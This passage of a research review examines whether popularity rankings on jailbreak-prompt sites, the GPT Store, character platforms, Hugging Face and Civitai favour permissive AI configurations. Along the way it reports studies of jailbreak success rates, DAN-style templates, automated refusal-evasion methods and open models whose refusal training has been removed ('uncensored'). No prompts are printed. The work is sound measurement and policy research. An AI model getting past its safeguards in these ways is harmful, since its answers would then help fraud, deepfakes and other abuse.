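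The study's definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion considerably. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if the classifier rated only the user's messages as toxic. A polite DAN prompt followed by a calm explanation of how to commit fraud could count as normal, while a user and a chatbot trading insults could count as a jailbreak. The results therefore describe offensive conversations more than the prompts people vote for. The case for a ceiling also relies on the absence of a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are unusually common, but distributions that don't follow a power law can also lack an upper limit.

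The finding that assistants grew safer rests on only part of the 2.2 million conversations, because only one dataset, WildChat, covered a long enough period to show a trend. Users' messages in WildChat stayed about as toxic and as complex as before, while the assistants' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet Shen and colleagues found the June version of GPT-3.5 almost as easy to jailbreak as the March one. Both results can be true, since a model can become less toxic in ordinary chats and remain vulnerable to a well-made jailbreak prompt.

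Even so, neither long-running dataset shows the rapid change that a fast arms race would produce, either in WildChat's users or in the prompts that Piet and colleagues followed.

### Do shared prompts still work in 2026?

Fixed, publicly known prompts now rarely work on the leading closed models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed templates, including a DAN-style one, on 7,826 harmful requests. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on its Fable 5. Automated methods that revise a request after each refusal had success rates of 4.7% to 8.5%. The ceiling that Creo and colleagues describe would not apply to these methods, because a model writes the prompts.

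Newer models are not always more resistant. A method that rewrites each request once, to make it more persuasive, succeeded on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 but 7.63% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1. Some of that increase may come from a change in the model that did the rewriting. Franco did not test the fixed templates on Fable 5.1.

Results differ for open models, which anyone can download. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026) comes closest to testing what people share, because it took its 73 prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, research papers and other sources. They succeeded 49 times on one small model and only once on another, although between 18 and 31 of the tests on each model timed out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 known attacks, some of them submitted by the public, to eight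 open models. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies that the five larger ones were on average about as safe with the attacks as without them.

A developer can update ChatGPT for everyone at once, but can't change a model people have already downloaded. An old prompt may therefore fail on ChatGPT but still work for people who run small models at home, and keep getting votes from them. This would weaken the second selector even if the prompts didn't improve.

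Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how success is scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one attack at 96.0% when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and at 2.7% when an AI judge checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one model, most of the answers they reviewed only restated the request. Comparisons within a study are safer. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models with a single judge and found that success generally fell on newer models.

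None of these tests ranked prompts by votes, so they can't show whether the most popular prompts of 2026 work better than obscure ones. One obvious source of such prompts is also gone, because Reddit banned its forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

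## Has any sharing site become more permissive over time?

The clearest rise in permissive content is on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where images rated as not suitable for all ages went from 41% of monthly posts in January 2023 to about 80% in December 2024. On Hugging Face, language models altered to stop refusing requests seem to have made up a growing share of uploads, though still only about 1%. Most of the studies of GPTs and AI characters described so far cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether these became more permissive.

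### Number, share of listings and share of use

To tell whether a platform has become more permissive, researchers need at least two measurements that use the same method. A single measurement can show that popular characters are more permissive than others, as they are on several character platforms, but that gap may have existed since the platform opened.

They also have to choose what to measure. Suppose a site lists 1,000 characters, 100 of them permissive, and a year later lists 10,000, 500 of them permissive. The number of permissive characters has risen fivefold, but their share of listings has fallen from 10% to 5%. Their share of chats could still have doubled, from 10% in the first year to 20% in the second. Someone arguing that the site was getting worse could cite the number of permissive characters or their share of chats, and the site's owner could cite their share of listings.

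Researchers who visit a site only once can try to rebuild its history from the dates on its listings, but they won't see items that have been removed. If moderators take months to find items that break the rules, the newest listings will contain more of them than the older ones, even if creators have published them at a constant rate.

### GPTs and characters

Several groups followed the GPT Store through 2024. Zhang and colleagues monitored two unofficial directories from January to October and saw the numbers of GPTs and builders grow quickly until May, then level off. Only 25% of the GPTs received updates. Zhao and colleagues rechecked GPTs they had already listed and visited the store's home page daily. They also found that some GPTs in an outside directory were no longer in the official store, and thought the builders or OpenAI had probably removed them.

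These records cover creation, updates and removals, but not how readily the average GPT answered a forbidden question. Su and colleagues could see only when a GPT was created and last updated. Those dates are a poor substitute because an update might make a GPT more permissive, make it stricter or just fix a typo. A GPT's behavior can also change without an update when OpenAI replaces the base model, much as the jailbreak prompts of 2023 stopped working.

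The tests of GPTs' behaviour in late 2024 and early 2025 can't show a trend either, because they measured different traits.

Studies of Character.AI are also hard to compare over time. Lee and Joseph finished collecting characters in January 2025, and Kieserman and colleagues started that April. The two teams chose and analysed characters differently, so any difference between their results could come from their methods rather than from a change in the site.

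### "Uncensored" models on Hugging Face

The records are longer for Hugging Face. The altered models there differ from configurations because their makers change the weights. They start with an open model and remove its tendency to refuse, either by training it further or by editing the weights directly, and often label the result "uncensored".

Two studies tested whether such models refuse less often. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, put 55 harmful questions to 84 models they had classed as uncensored and 22 they had classed as censored. The uncensored models answered 69.29% without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23.12% for the censored ones. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, reported that 20 altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for five unaltered ones. The published version, which appeared a month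 later, gives 80.0% and 19.2%, counting partial answers as compliance.

Sokhansanj's averages cover only the 20 test models, which were chosen to favour large, recent ones from different families. The study's full set of 8,608 models came from a search of names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay". Still, both studies found a wide gap, so the number of uncensored models is a reasonable stand-in for the number of permissive ones.

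Lin and colleagues report that the number of newly created uncensored models grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. They don't say what period each count covers, but it is almost certainly a month. A steady rise from 42 to 872 a month would add up to about 11,000 models, close to the 11,598 they found in total. Weekly counts would add up to more than 40,000, and 872 can't be a running total if the final count three months later was 11,598.

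### Did uncensored models grow faster than the rest?

Hugging Face as a whole was also growing fast. It held 74,970 models on October 1, 2022, according to *What's documented in AI?* (2024), and 555,755 on March 18, 2024, according to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024). If growth between those dates was exponential, people added about 18,000 models in April 2023. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) reports that the second million took 335 days, or about 91,000 models a month. That period includes March 2025.

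By this rough estimate, all uploads grew about fivefold while uncensored ones grew about twentyfold, so the uncensored share of new models rose from about 0.2% to about 1%. These figures may overstate the change. The starting figure is low because the increase began in April 2023. The total also includes models for speech, images and other tasks. If language models became a larger part of Hugging Face over those two years, the uncensored share of language models rose by less.

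Early open models also had less refusal training to remove. Lin and colleagues' count includes GPT-J and GPT-Neo, whose developers had not trained them to refuse. Once companies released open models that did refuse, people had a reason to publish versions altered to comply. Part of the growth in uncensored models may therefore reflect stricter starting models rather than a growing taste for permissive ones.

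The 11,598 uncensored models were about 0.6% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in their 2025 study. They are sometimes compared with the "over 700,000" models the site hosted, which gives about 1.7%, but that total dates from June 2024 and the data on uncensored models from July 2025. Lin and colleagues may have missed some uncensored models, because they searched for likely candidates and examined 17,104 of them rather than the whole site.

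### The jump in late 2025

Sokhansanj saw growth slowing by August 2025 and suggested that companies were releasing fewer notable base models to alter. The slowdown did not last, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that. Unless total uploads to Hugging Face also nearly quadrupled, uncensored models' share of them rose. 10a Labs does not compare its counts with total uploads, and it used an AI model to sort the search results without a human check.

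The jump coincided with the release of a free tool that automated the alteration. The tool produced 132 new models in November, 55.5% of the month's originals. The number of people making uncensored models also rose, from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Production can evidently rise quickly when the work gets easier, regardless of users' preferences or a site's ranking.

These counts depend heavily on what the researchers include. Besides 3,471 originals, 10a Labs found 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed versions that run more easily on home computers. Originals and other uploads together peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Comparing that peak with Lin and colleagues' 872 for March 2025 would suggest almost no change in a year, even though originals nearly quadrupled within 10a Labs' own data.

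A few accounts can also shift the totals. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 of the 1,303 accounts hosted 54% of the models, and one account hosted 1,593. Many of these models are repackaged copies, and 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the copies. After the data collection ended, one of those three profiles disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, including 936 copies. A researcher who rebuilt the same history today would find fewer uncensored uploads in 2024 and 2025 than 10a Labs did.

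### How much do people use them?

Share of use is harder to follow over time. Hugging Face provides a model's total downloads but no history, so *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) began recording the totals daily in September 2024. Even a complete record would show only downloads. People run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't monitor them (WYSU, 2026). One person may download a model several times, or download it once and use it every day.

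Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model is a poor guide to a typical model's downloads. Only 7.91% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so over nine in ten were below the average. The ten most downloaded models accounted for about 47% of all downloads, and most of those ten were general-purpose models that people download for many reasons. Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone had almost 20 million downloads. Without the top ten, the average falls to about 8,100, which is probably still far above the typical figure.

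Sokhansanj's narrower search gives a better idea of the scale. The 8,608 models had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million of one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of those downloads and 20 supplied 85.8%. (In the paper's abstract, the 60.6% is the share of the top 5% of accounts, but in the results it is the share of the top five.) Download counts were unavailable for about a tenth of the models. The data are a single total from September 2025, so they can't show whether the uncensored share of downloads was rising.

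### Sexual images on Civitai

Civitai hosts image models and adapters, which are small add-on files that let a model reproduce a style, a character or a particular person's face. Users also post the images they make. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on more than 40 million of these images, including the site's rating for each. They count an image as "not safe for work" if its rating is above the mildest, so the category ranges from suggestive pictures to explicit pornography.

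| Month | Images posted | Share not safe for work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
| July 2023 | 324,691 | 50% |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 59% |
| April 2024 | 1,854,660 | 73% |
| July 2024 | 3,518,577 | 81% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

The share was 53% for all of 2023 and 78% for all of 2024. The number of images with the mildest rating grew about 70-fold between the first and last months of the table, while the number of other images grew about 400-fold.

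Wagner and Cetinic think the site's design contributes to this growth. Users can reward creators with a virtual currency and vote on which models to feature, and creators may add popular tags such as "sexy" to get more exposure. Consistent with this, an earlier study they cite found that not-safe-for-work images got more engagement on Civitai than other images.

The timing fits a popularity effect less well. The share stayed close to 50% from February to September 2023 and close to 80% from June 2024 onward, with most of the rise in between. If popularity steadily pulled creators toward sexual content, we would expect a more gradual change. A new base model, a change in how Civitai rates images or an influx of new users could all produce a sudden rise. An influx is plausible because monthly posts grew almost sevenfold during 2024. The ratings are also imperfect, since automatic classifiers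 wrongly flag images of women as explicit more often than images of men.

This is also a different kind of permissiveness from answering dangerous questions. Civitai allowed sexual images, so most of them didn't break its rules. Models of real people are more troubling, because anyone who downloads one can make sexual images of the person it depicts without their consent.

### Models of real people

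*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads. The first appeared in November 2022, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These are counts, not shares. Wagner and Cetinic found that 15.27% of Civitai's adapters imitated real people in January 2025, but that is a single measurement. The closest evidence of a trend in share is for Flux, a family of image models released in August 2024. The share of new Flux adapters that imitated real people rose steadily from then until December, when it reached 44.3%. But five months is short, and Hawkins and colleagues left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads. If that filter applies to the monthly figures, the latest months include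 only adapters that reached 250 downloads quickly, which could distort the trend.

Hawkins and colleagues also compared listings with downloads for Flux and the older Stable Diffusion family. The table shows their results for Civitai. "Sexual" here means the name openly advertised sexual content.

| Type of adapter | Share of listings | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, Stable Diffusion | 11% | 8.5% |
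| Real people, Flux | 35% | 21% |
| Sexual, Stable Diffusion | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Sexual, Flux | 5.3% | 12% |

Flux adapters of real people made up a smaller share of downloads than of listings, while sexual adapters' share of downloads was more than twice their share of listings. Counting only listings would overestimate use of the first group and underestimate use of the second. The smaller share for real people may be partly because many of those adapters were new and had had little time to collect downloads.

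Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026). Such models' share of the site's listings should therefore have dropped sharply, but data from Civitai alone would not include the copies that users uploaded elsewhere.

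## Is ranking the cause, or do demand, base models and moderation explain the pattern?

Base models, and the way platforms tune them, explain most of the difference in permissiveness between sites. Why popular characters are less safe than others on the same site is much less clear. Ranking could be responsible, but so could users' own preferences. The studies of GPTs and AI characters can't separate the two, because they observed ranked sites as they were and can't show what people would have picked from an unranked list. Experiments with songs show that ranking can change what becomes popular, but they did not measure permissiveness.

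### Explanations that don't need ranking

People who want a permissive configuration may search for one. In 2024, Su and colleagues searched the GPT Store for "girlfriend" and found several AI girlfriends, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Anyone who searched for that word could find these GPTs, whether or not a ranking promoted them.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) recounts a debate about YouTube that went in a similar direction. Many researchers suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. Later studies it cites found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. If demand works the same way on character platforms, shuffling the listings would hardly change which characters get the chats, because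 users would search more and scroll further to find the same ones.

The base model could determine how permissive a whole site is, whatever its users want. In tests by Wei and colleagues, safety varied far more between platforms than between popular and other characters on the same platform. The kinds of failure also suggest that the base models are responsible. General-purpose models gave almost no unsafe answers to questions about unfair representation or false beliefs, but the median character platform gave unsafe answers to about 60% of them. It is hard to see why so many creators would independently want such answers.

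A shared model can't fully explain the pattern, though. Wei and colleagues divided each general-purpose model's answers into 100 sets of 50, treating each set as a different character, and the sets' scores varied only as much as chance would predict. Real characters' scores varied more than that on all 16 platforms, so their configurations matter too. A change of base model would probably shift the scores of popular and obscure characters together.

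Early luck surely decides many individual successes, but it can't easily explain why popular characters scored worse on most platforms.

Finally, creators with permissive tastes may arrive in greater numbers even without a ranking to encourage them. The GPT Store's early history supports this. Shen and colleagues found misused GPTs dating from November 7, 2023, the day after OpenAI introduced GPTs. All ten of their misuse scenarios had appeared by November 27, more than six weeks before the store opened with its public rankings. About 92% of the builders who made a misused GPT made only one, so most were not repeating a formula that had worked for them. On character platforms, Graphika describes communities on Reddit, 4chan and Discord whose members help each other build characters with the potential for harm, which gives them an audience and a source of ideas outside any platform's list.

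New arrivals could raise the share of permissive listings over time, as may have happened on Civitai. But they don't explain why popular characters are less safe than others on the same site, unless the creators of permissive characters also joined earlier or write better.

### How removals can hide a link

If moderators tend to remove popular rule-breaking items first, the items left for researchers to test may show no link between popularity and rule-breaking, even if the ranking favours items that break the rules.

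Suppose a store has 1,000 compliant GPTs and 200 that break the rules. The ranking favours rule-breakers, so 20% of them become popular, compared with 10% of the compliant GPTs. Moderators then remove 40 rule-breakers. The last two rows of the table show two ways the moderators might choose which 40 to remove.

| | Popular rule-breakers | Share of popular GPTs | Obscure rule-breakers | Share of obscure GPTs |
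|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any removals | 40 | 28.6% | 160 | 15.1% |
| Popular ones first (24 popular, 16 obscure removed) | 16 | 13.8% | 144 | 13.8% |
| Regardless of popularity (8 popular, 32 obscure removed) | 32 | 24.2% | 128 | 12.5% |

In this example, when moderators remove popular rule-breakers first, a researcher who tests every remaining GPT finds the same rate of violations among popular and obscure ones, because two effects cancel exactly. Rule-breakers began with 2.25 times the odds of being popular that compliant GPTs had (1 to 4, compared with 1 to 9), but obscure rule-breakers were then 2.25 times as likely to survive moderation as popular ones (90% compared with 40%). If moderators removed six more of the popular rule-breakers, popular GPTs would look more compliant than obscure ones. If they ignored popularity but made the original number of removals, the link between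 popularity and violations would still be clearly visible.

Platforms have good reasons to deal with popular items first. *How Meta prioritizes content for review* lists three main factors in deciding what Meta's human reviewers see first: how quickly people are sharing a post, how harmful it could be, and how likely it is to break the rules. User reports have a similar effect even without such a policy. If one chat in 10,000 leads to a report, a GPT with 100 chats has about a 1% chance of having been reported, while one with 20,000 chats has about an 86% chance.

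### Does this explain the GPT Store?

The test of 782 GPTs that found almost no link between a GPT's number of chats and rule-breaking began in late November 2024. By September 25, OpenAI had removed 1,316 of the 1,804 misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues had reported two weeks before, so the test covered the GPTs that remained after a large removal. Removals could also explain the odd result that GPTs playing a romantic partner had far fewer chats than relationship coaches, since the more popular virtual partners may already have been removed.

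There is evidence against this account too. Shen and colleagues compiled their list based on what GPTs advertised, not how popular they were, so the September removals may have had little to do with popularity. The GPT for evading AI detectors that ranked 18th in its category is also hard to explain if OpenAI reliably caught popular rule-breaking GPTs early.

Shen and colleagues' data could help settle this, because they collected interaction counts every two weeks and noted when each GPT disappeared. If the rule-breaking GPTs that were removed had many more interactions than surviving ones of the same age, the near-zero result would be weak evidence of what the ranking favoured.

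A simpler explanation is that most custom GPTs were about as permissive as ordinary ChatGPT, which left little difference for users or a ranking to favour. This explains the GPT Store result at least as well as removals do, without assuming anything about how OpenAI chose which GPTs to remove.

Character platforms have more variation, and some may also remove less. Graphika found thousands of personas sexualising minors on Chub AI, which suggests the site removed very little. Light moderation would leave popular personas that break the rules in place, which fits the clearer link between popularity and unsafe answers on these platforms. But Wei and colleagues measured answers, not removals, and Character.AI fits this explanation less well, because it bars explicit characters yet had some of the strongest evidence of a gap.

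Removal logs with dates and chat counts would allow a proper comparison, and regulators may be able to get such data. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Character.AI, Chub AI and two other services to answer specific questions about their safety systems and processes, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

### What happened when researchers ranked songs

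The music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, MusicLab, measured what people chose both with and without information about other people's choices. The researchers recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it for free.

About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads show which songs people preferred when they chose independently. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", with about 700 people per world in each experiment. These participants could also see how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so they show eight ways the same market could develop.

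The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each participant saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the second, the songs were in a single column, and participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded ones at the top.

In both experiments, success was more unequal in every world than among the people who chose independently. It was also harder to predict, because the same song could have very different shares of the downloads in two worlds. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment. Songs that people liked when choosing independently still did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

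MusicLab doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of song order. In the second experiment, the groups differed both in the order of the songs and in whether they could see download counts. Comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate it either, because they ran one after the other with different layouts and different people. Salganik and colleagues' supplement reports that 36% of participants in the first were female, compared with 74% in the second. The first experiment shows that counts matter even when the order is random, so a character platform that shuffled its listings but left the chat counts visible would probably still have some of the same effect.

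A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, showed participants an inverted version of the songs' true popularity in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the inversion was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole.

In MusicLab, the most-liked songs tended to gain a disproportionately large lead when people could see what others had downloaded, especially in the ranked version. If the same holds for characters, a mild preference for permissive ones could become a large difference in the number of chats. But luck would still play a large part on any single site. We can observe only one outcome for the GPT Store, and it might have been different with the same GPTs and users.

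MusicLab differs from persona platforms in some ways. At least half of its participants listened to no more than one song, and people can hear most of what a song offers in a few minutes. But a user may talk to a character for weeks without asking anything that would show how permissive it is. Jailbreak prompts are more like songs, because people quickly find out whether they work. MusicLab also used a fixed list of songs, so it can't show whether musicians would have started to imitate the most popular ones.

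### Twitter's ranked feed

Twitter's feed is a better test of whether ranking can favour a particular kind of content. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, as well as the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

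The researchers compared each person's ranked and chronological feeds, and did not randomly assign people to use one or the other. This comparison controls for whom a person follows, which earlier studies of emotional content often didn't do. The results below are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary among tweets in the chronological feed. A positive number means a higher score in the ranked feed.

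| What users judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Whether they want to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Whether they want to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranked feed was considerably angrier, but users valued its tweets only slightly more overall and valued its political tweets less. Demand alone doesn't explain this very well if demand means what people say they want. But Twitter's own randomised experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so they did want it if demand is measured by time spent. The same ambiguity would arise with AI characters, since a user may spend hours with a possessive mafia boss and say afterwards that they would rather have done something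 else.

The audit shows that a ranking can increase a trait beyond what people's choice of accounts would produce. However, Twitter predicts what each person will engage with, while the popularity lists on character platforms mostly show what many people have already used. Twitter also shows people tweets they didn't ask for, whereas someone browsing characters has to pick one and start talking. A popularity list could therefore have a smaller effect.

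The long-term effect could also be larger than these numbers, because the audit covered a single moment. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because angry tweets spread further, those tweets appear in the chronological feed too, and the difference between the feeds shrinks. Any comparison of a ranked and an unranked list on an old character platform would have the same problem, because creators would already have spent years adapting to the ranking.

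### Do people stay for what a home page shows them?

Prominence can bring in people who don't stay. In *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied 2019 activity on Reddit's largest conspiracy forum. After the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in jail on August 10, posts from the forum reached Reddit's home page, where many people saw them without looking for the forum. The researchers compared people who first posted in the month after his death with those who first posted in the five weeks between his arrest and death.

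The people who arrived after the death stopped posting sooner, whether or not their first post was about Epstein. Their language also stayed slightly further from that of long-standing members than the language of people who had joined to discuss Epstein's arrest did. Long-standing members' toxicity fell by 1.14 standard deviations on the day of the death and had not clearly rebounded by the end of the year. They may have behaved better because more people were watching, or moderators may have become stricter.

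This fits the view that lasting use depends on demand and that prominence mostly adds brief visits. But Attanasio and colleagues used the date of each person's first post to infer how they had found the forum, and other events that summer could have affected who joined. The paper also associates home-page visibility with a large influx, yet it counts 135,641 newcomers in the five weeks before the death and 97,275 in the month after it.

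If prominence works this way on character platforms, a high position should increase chat sessions more than messages, because many people would try the character once and leave. Permissive characters that lead in messages would then be better evidence of demand than those that lead only in sessions. The drop in toxicity also suggests that creators may tone down characters that become famous.

### An experiment that could decide it

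A platform could answer most of these questions by showing some users a random order. The most informative version would borrow MusicLab's separate worlds by making, say, 24 copies of the platform's catalogue, all on the same base model, and randomly assigning each user and each creator to one copy. Eight copies would list characters by popularity and show chat counts. Eight more would give each user a different random order and hide the counts. The last eight would use a random order but show the counts, which would separate the effect of position from the effect of knowing what other people like.

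Before the trial, researchers would put a fixed set of test questions to every character, so no user would need to ask anything dangerous. They could then weight each character's unsafety score by its number of chats in each copy and compare the averages. Search would stay on, because users who look for permissive characters by name are evidence of demand.

The second half of the trial would follow the creators, each of whom would see only the listings in their own copy. Researchers would put the same questions to every new character these creators published, running each one on the same model. They would test each character on the day it appeared so that later removals wouldn't distort the results.

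| Main cause | Characters that users choose | Characters that creators publish next |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | More permissive in the ranked copies | More permissive in the ranked copies |
| Demand | Equally permissive under any order | About the same under any order |
| Base model | Scores depend little on the order and change for all characters if the model changes | Same |
| Chance | Copies differ, but no order is more permissive on average | Same |
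| Arrival of permissive creators | About the same under any order | Newcomers' first characters are already permissive under any order |

The result would probably be mixed. For example, users might choose slightly more permissive characters in the ranked copies, while creators kept making the same kinds of characters as before. Ranking would then affect what people use without making the site's listings more permissive.

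Such a trial needs many copies as well as many users, because people in the same copy influence each other. Suppose luck alone gives the chat-weighted unsafety score a standard deviation of 0.04 between copies. With eight copies for each order, researchers would almost always detect a difference of 0.1 between two orders, but they would miss a difference of 0.05 about a third of the time.

Researchers may not need a company's permission to run the trial. For *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, a team built a platform modelled on Character.AI, with varied ready-made characters and a prompt every five minutes asking users about their mood. Researchers could run the user half of the trial on a similar platform, but the creator half would be more convincing on a live site, where creators compete for a real audience.

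## Which changes to ranking reduce the pull toward permissive configurations?

Changes to ranking can reduce how often people see borderline material, but the measured reductions are usually partial, and some accounts make up for lost views by posting more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from social media. None of the studies cited here changed the ranking on a character platform, a GPT store or a prompt site, so we have to infer how well these changes would work there.

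### Demotion near the line

In a 2018 note quoted by Social Media Today, Zuckerberg proposed showing posts less as they get more sensational, so that creators would have no incentive to approach the limit of what is allowed. This works only if the reduction in reach grows faster than the engagement that posts gain by being more sensational.

Suppose a site would normally show each of three characters 10,000 times, and people are more likely to start a chat with the more permissive ones. The numbers are invented.

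| Character | Chats per 1,000 showings | Chats with no penalty | Chats if the site cuts showings by 75% at the line only | Chats if it also cuts them by 50% halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Halfway to the line | 30 | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| At the line | 40 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

Without a penalty, the creator does best with a character at the limit of what the rules allow. If the penalty applies only at that limit, the creator does best with a character halfway between mild and the limit, and so still has a reason to loosen a mild one. Only the gradual penalty makes the mild character the best choice. Its main drawback is that it also penalizes characters that are nowhere near breaking a rule.

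The site also has to know how close each item comes to breaking its rules. YouTube asks outside evaluators to judge a sample of videos, with up to nine opinions on each, and trains models on their judgments to assess the rest. An evaluator can watch a video, but would have to question a character to find out what it will answer.

### YouTube's 2019 change

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. The videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, by that autumn Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The South China Morning Post reported that YouTube did not release the underlying numbers, such as how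 much time people still spent watching these videos.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) provide an independent check in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the videos that YouTube suggested after the latest upload from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They used a classifier to estimate the share of suggestions that promoted conspiracy theories. That share fell from almost 10% at its peak to a low of 3%. When they gave more weight to suggestions that followed popular videos, the share reached its low in May 2019 and then rose, ending only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

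The two figures are compatible because YouTube measured watch time, while the researchers measured suggestions to a viewer with no history. Even the 40% may overstate the effect, since the announcement came just after a surge in conspiracy recommendations that might have faded anyway.

Demotion seems to have worked best on the subjects YouTube had named. Faddoul and colleagues rarely saw suggestions for videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, but other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly. The gains may not have lasted. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) found that recommendations about 9/11 and vaccines had got worse, and attributed some of the changes to new uploads rather than to YouTube's ranking.

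Demoting content on one site can also affect other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) examined links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. Users on both sites shared the conspiracy videos that YouTube had demoted less often after the change. But Reddit users shared more videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories, possibly because less blatant videos replaced the demoted ones. A similar shift on a character platform might be an improvement if creators replaced characters that explain how to commit fraud with ones that only boast about it.

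### Fewer views per post, but more posts

Facebook announced its penalty for borderline posts in November 2018 (Bloomberg, *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts*, 2018). The outside measurements cover two related demotions.

One Facebook downranking rule applied to groups and websites that repeatedly shared false information. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* found that engagement per post fell by a median of 16% in groups that had publicly complained of a restriction, and by 31% in groups identified from fact-checkers' data. For websites, engagement per article fell by 41% to 47%. However, the groups' total engagement showed no downward trend during 2021, and they kept posting about as much as before, with the same share of links to unreliable sites. Group administrators could also easily evade the rule by deleting a post,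 which cancelled the strike it had earned.

The other demotion covered political content in general. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, analysed 2.5 million Facebook posts from Italian politicians and from political fringe accounts that he calls extremist. Between early 2021 and the low point of 2023–25, average views per post fell by 72% for re-elected members of parliament and by 24% for the fringe accounts. The fringe accounts also posted 61.5% more often, and their total weekly views rose by 13.7%. Giglietto can't tell whether they posted more in response to the policy, but the result shows how extra volume can outweigh a demotion.

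Volume would be an even bigger problem in a store where people can publish a configuration in minutes. If a demotion halves the showings of each listing, a creator who publishes two near-copies recovers all the lost showings. A site could prevent this by applying the penalty to the creator's total showings, although creators might then open more accounts.

### Ranking by what users say they want

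A site could also replace chat counts with a measure by which permissive items are less likely to rank highly. Milli and colleagues tested a similar change on the tweets from their Twitter audit by selecting the ones each user said they most wanted to see. This hypothetical feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side than Twitter's own ranking, but it may have favoured tweets that users already agreed with. Pandey and Milli point out that each user had a pool of only 20 tweets, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Nobody used the feed, so we don't know whether people would have spent less time on it.

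A later study of X (formerly Twitter) found that the main feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with users' values than posts that matched them (Stanford University, 2026). The team built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by values users choose, but warned that it could end up echoing users' tastes.

A character platform could ask users the next day whether a long chat had been worth their time. This would help if people regret their chats with permissive characters, but it would do little about users who wanted a permissive answer and were glad to get one. Users of jailbreak sites already say what they want by voting, and they favour prompts that get past refusals.

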